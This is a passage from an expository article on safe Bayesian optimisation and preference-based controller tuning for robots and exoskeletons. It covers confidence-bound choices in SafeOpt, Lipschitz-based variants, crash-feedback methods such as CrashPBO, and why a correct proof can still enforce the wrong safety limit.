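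The outdoor settings also weakened the protection against disturbances. If the tracking error can reach 0.2, the formula allows the robot to go 0.4 centimetres past the boundary with the laboratory settings and 2 centimetres with the outdoor ones. Both distances are small, but the second is nearly five times the first. The user was never asked about this distance.

An engineer could keep the proof valid by offering the person only settings that satisfy the theorem. However, Cosner and colleagues report only one such setting, and it was useless for the task, so the person might have few useful settings to choose from. Better cameras would help because they reduce perception error, which lowers the required margins.

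### Safe Bayesian optimisation

The quadruped's user labelled some settings as unsafe only after the robot had tried them. Safe Bayesian optimisation aims to avoid such trials altogether. Stenger and colleagues trace its introduction to robotics to a 2016 study of controller tuning. The best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, works as follows:

1. The engineer supplies at least one setting that is known to be safe, a measurable safety quantity, such as the smallest clearance during a run, and the lowest acceptable value of that quantity.
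2. After each trial, a Gaussian process estimates the quantity for every setting, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ.
3. The algorithm treats a setting as safe only if the lower confidence bound μ − βσ, together with an assumption about how quickly the quantity can change between settings, keeps it above the limit.
4. Among these settings, it tries the most uncertain one that could be the best or could help to enlarge the safe region.

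Comparisons don't show where the acceptable limit lies, so someone has to measure the safety quantity.

The guarantee requires β to be large enough that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, the true values lie within the confidence bounds at every setting and in every round. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) object that, as far as they know, every earlier implementation set β by a rule of thumb, usually β = 2, which voids the guarantee. In their simulations, such rules led to substantial violations of the bounds even on fairly easy problems.

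A valid formula exists. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give

$$\beta=B+\frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{2\ln\left(\frac{1}{\delta}\det\left(I+\frac{K}{\lambda}\right)\right)} .$$

R bounds the measurement noise, λ is the noise variance assumed in the Gaussian process, K is the kernel matrix of the settings tried so far, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. B is an upper limit on the unknown function's norm, which measures its size and roughness relative to the kernel. With R = 0.1, λ = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and B = 3, the formula gives β = 6.9 after one trial. If values below zero are unsafe and an untried setting has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, its lower bound is 0.4 with β = 2, so the algorithm may try it. Raising β to 6.9 lowers the bound to −1.07, and the algorithm must not try the setting.

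The harder problem is that nobody knows B. A function with one bump of the kernel's own shape and height 3 has a norm of 3. Two such bumps far apart give a norm of about 4.2, and features sharper than the kernel raise it further. To bound the norm, an engineer would need to know the number, height and sharpness of the safety quantity's bumps across all settings, including untried ones. Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers currently can't derive such a bound from what they usually know about a machine. In their experiments, setting B too low caused unsafe trials.

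Their repair, called LoSBO, uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the safety quantity can change between neighbouring settings, and a limit E on the measurement error. If a trial at setting x gave the measurement y, the algorithm may try another setting x′ when

$$y-E-L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert\ge\text{the lowest acceptable value}.$$

If the measured clearance at one setting is 5 centimetres, accurate to within 1 centimetre, the true clearance is at least 4 centimetres. If changing a gain by one unit changes the clearance by at most 2 centimetres, gains up to two units away are also safe. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) extends this rule to several safety quantities, each with its own bounds on rate of change (L) and measurement error (E), and a setting must satisfy the rule for all of them.

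An engineer can at least reason about L in physical terms. But if the clearance can really change by 4 centimetres per unit, a gain two units away could cause a collision. Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, so this guarantee too can depend on a model of the machine.

Another solution is to estimate B from the data. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) generate random functions that fit the measurements so far and use the larger norms among them as a guide. Their theorem requires at least 46 random functions for 95% confidence that the chance of underestimating the true norm is at most 10%. With δ = 0.05, all trials are then safe with probability at least 85.5%. They tested the method in robot simulations and on a real inverted pendulum.

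The theorem does not require the constant B to be known, but it assumes that the norms of the real function and the random functions come from the same probability distribution. The researchers choose how to generate the random functions, including the range of their coefficients, but the machine's behaviour is not generated this way. If the real function is much rougher than the random ones, the estimate of B can be too low.

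A strict guarantee can also stop the search altogether. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (Wei, Yi and colleagues, 2024) reports that SafeOpt failed to expand its initial safe region on a test problem with 1,000 variables. The paper's own algorithm requires only that each trial be safe with a chosen probability. It controlled a simulated arm with 55 hand-related muscles, and the researchers also used it to tune electrical stimulation that moves a person's muscles. But a per-trial probability is a much weaker guarantee. If each trial independently has a 90% chance of being safe, the chance that all of 50 trials are safe is only 0.5%.

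### Learning from violations

Some methods allow the first bad trials but try to avoid repeating them. In *C-GLISp*, a person compares trials and also says whether each one was feasible and whether it was satisfactory. The algorithm estimates the chance that an untried setting is feasible by averaging the feasibility answers for tested settings, with more weight on those nearby. If a feasible neighbour has a weight of 0.75 and an infeasible one has 0.25, the estimate is 75%. It penalises settings with low estimates when choosing the next trial.

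On the hardest of its three test functions, C-GLISp ended with a feasible setting in 96 of 100 runs, compared with 66 for plain GLISp and 33 for a form of preferential Bayesian optimisation. However, its results were less accurate. Among the runs that ended with a feasible setting, the typical result was −0.358 for C-GLISp and −0.522 for GLISp, against a best possible value of −0.584. The run counts cover only the final setting, not the infeasible settings each algorithm tried along the way. C-GLISp penalises risky settings but doesn't exclude them, so a high expected utility can still outweigh the risk.

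*Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026) introduced a simpler method, CrashPBO. When a person reports a crash, the algorithm records that the crashed setting lost a comparison with every successful setting, whether tried before or after it. With ten successes and three crashes, this adds 30 artificial comparisons, which lower the estimated utility around the crashes.

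Tests of the method used artificial functions, with a threshold that made about half of all settings crash. The table shows the average number of crashes per trial under three ways of choosing pairs.

| Settings in each comparison | Without crash reports | With crash reports |
|---|---|---|
| A new setting and the best so far | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| A new setting and the previous one | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Two new settings | 0.18 | 0.12 |

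The reduction in the first row is 63%. Final performance was slightly better with crash reports in all three cases. SafeOpt, run with the usual β = 2, crashed rarely when its assumptions about the function were correct, but found settings no better than those from random search. On standard test functions, where the assumptions did not hold, it crashed slightly more often than CrashPBO.

Menn and colleagues then used CrashPBO on three real machines. Three people each tuned a small drone's backflip in 15 trials, with two or three crashes per person. A trial typically took 75 seconds with a crash, including the reset, and 25 seconds without one. On a motor-driven pendulum that has to swing upright, 4 of 20 trials failed with CrashPBO, 8 without crash reports and 9 with random settings. With a small weight added to the pendulum, the counts were 6, 8 and 12. Each of these counts comes from a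 single run, so differences of this size could be chance.

On the third machine, a one-wheeled balancing robot, the operator reported "crashes" when it turned too slowly. The method allows this because it defines a crash as any unwanted behaviour from which the machine can recover. The algorithm therefore treats a report of slow turning the same way as a report of a fall. If someone wrongly reports one good run as a crash after ten successes, the algorithm receives ten false comparisons.

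Menn and colleagues state that the method does not guarantee safety. It can learn where crashes occur only after some have happened. Two or three crashes of a small drone take a few minutes to recover from, but the same number of falls in an exoskeleton could injure the wearer.

### Can a preference define the safe set?

Some limits should come from people because these limits cannot be derived from equations of motion. The person affected knows how closely a robot can pass before it frightens them or how far a sore knee can bend before it hurts, and a few labels may be enough to set such a limit. A user can also reasonably decide that a robot may brush against a cardboard box to get through a gap.

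For other hazards, the person can only report what they notice, and rare failures are especially easy to miss. Suppose an exoskeleton setting causes a fall once in 10,000 steps, and each trial lasts 100 steps. The wearer will fall in about 1% of trials and will honestly label the setting safe in the rest. At 5,000 steps a day, the same wearer would fall about once every two days.

The labels in these studies also apply to controller settings, whereas the safe set of a barrier function consists of states of the machine. Labelling a whole run unsafe does not identify when it became unsafe, which may be before anything looks wrong. For example, a cart heading for a wall at 1 metre per second that can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs half a metre to stop, so at 0.3 metres from the wall a collision is already unavoidable. A person can say that hitting the wall is unacceptable, but working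 out which combinations of speed and distance still allow the cart to stop requires knowing how well it brakes.

Combining safety and preference on one scale can also let preferences outweigh safety labels. In SA-LineCoSpar, winning a comparison raises a setting's estimated utility even if the person has labelled that setting unsafe, and enough wins can lift it above the safety threshold. C-GLISp avoids this by estimating feasibility and preference separately, but it still trades one against the other when it chooses a trial. If a limit must hold whatever the person prefers, the engineer has to enforce it outside the learned utility, for example with a filter whose margins the search can't reduce below their proven values.

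### A valid proof of the wrong limit

A proof covers only the stated constraint, even when all its assumptions hold. The quadruped's barrier function constrains the distance between its body and the obstacles. The robot could satisfy this constraint at every moment and still slip on wet grass or step on something too low for the cameras to detect. Similarly, an engineer might prove that an exoskeleton never bends the knee past 45 degrees, but the wearer could still fall backwards with both knees nearly straight.

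An engineer checks the proof by examining the equations of motion, the bounds on their errors, and the limits of the motors and sensors. Checking whether 45 degrees is the right limit requires evidence from clinicians, injury records and the wearer. If a wearer reports pain at 30 degrees, the limit is wrong for that person, even though the proof for 45 degrees is still correct.
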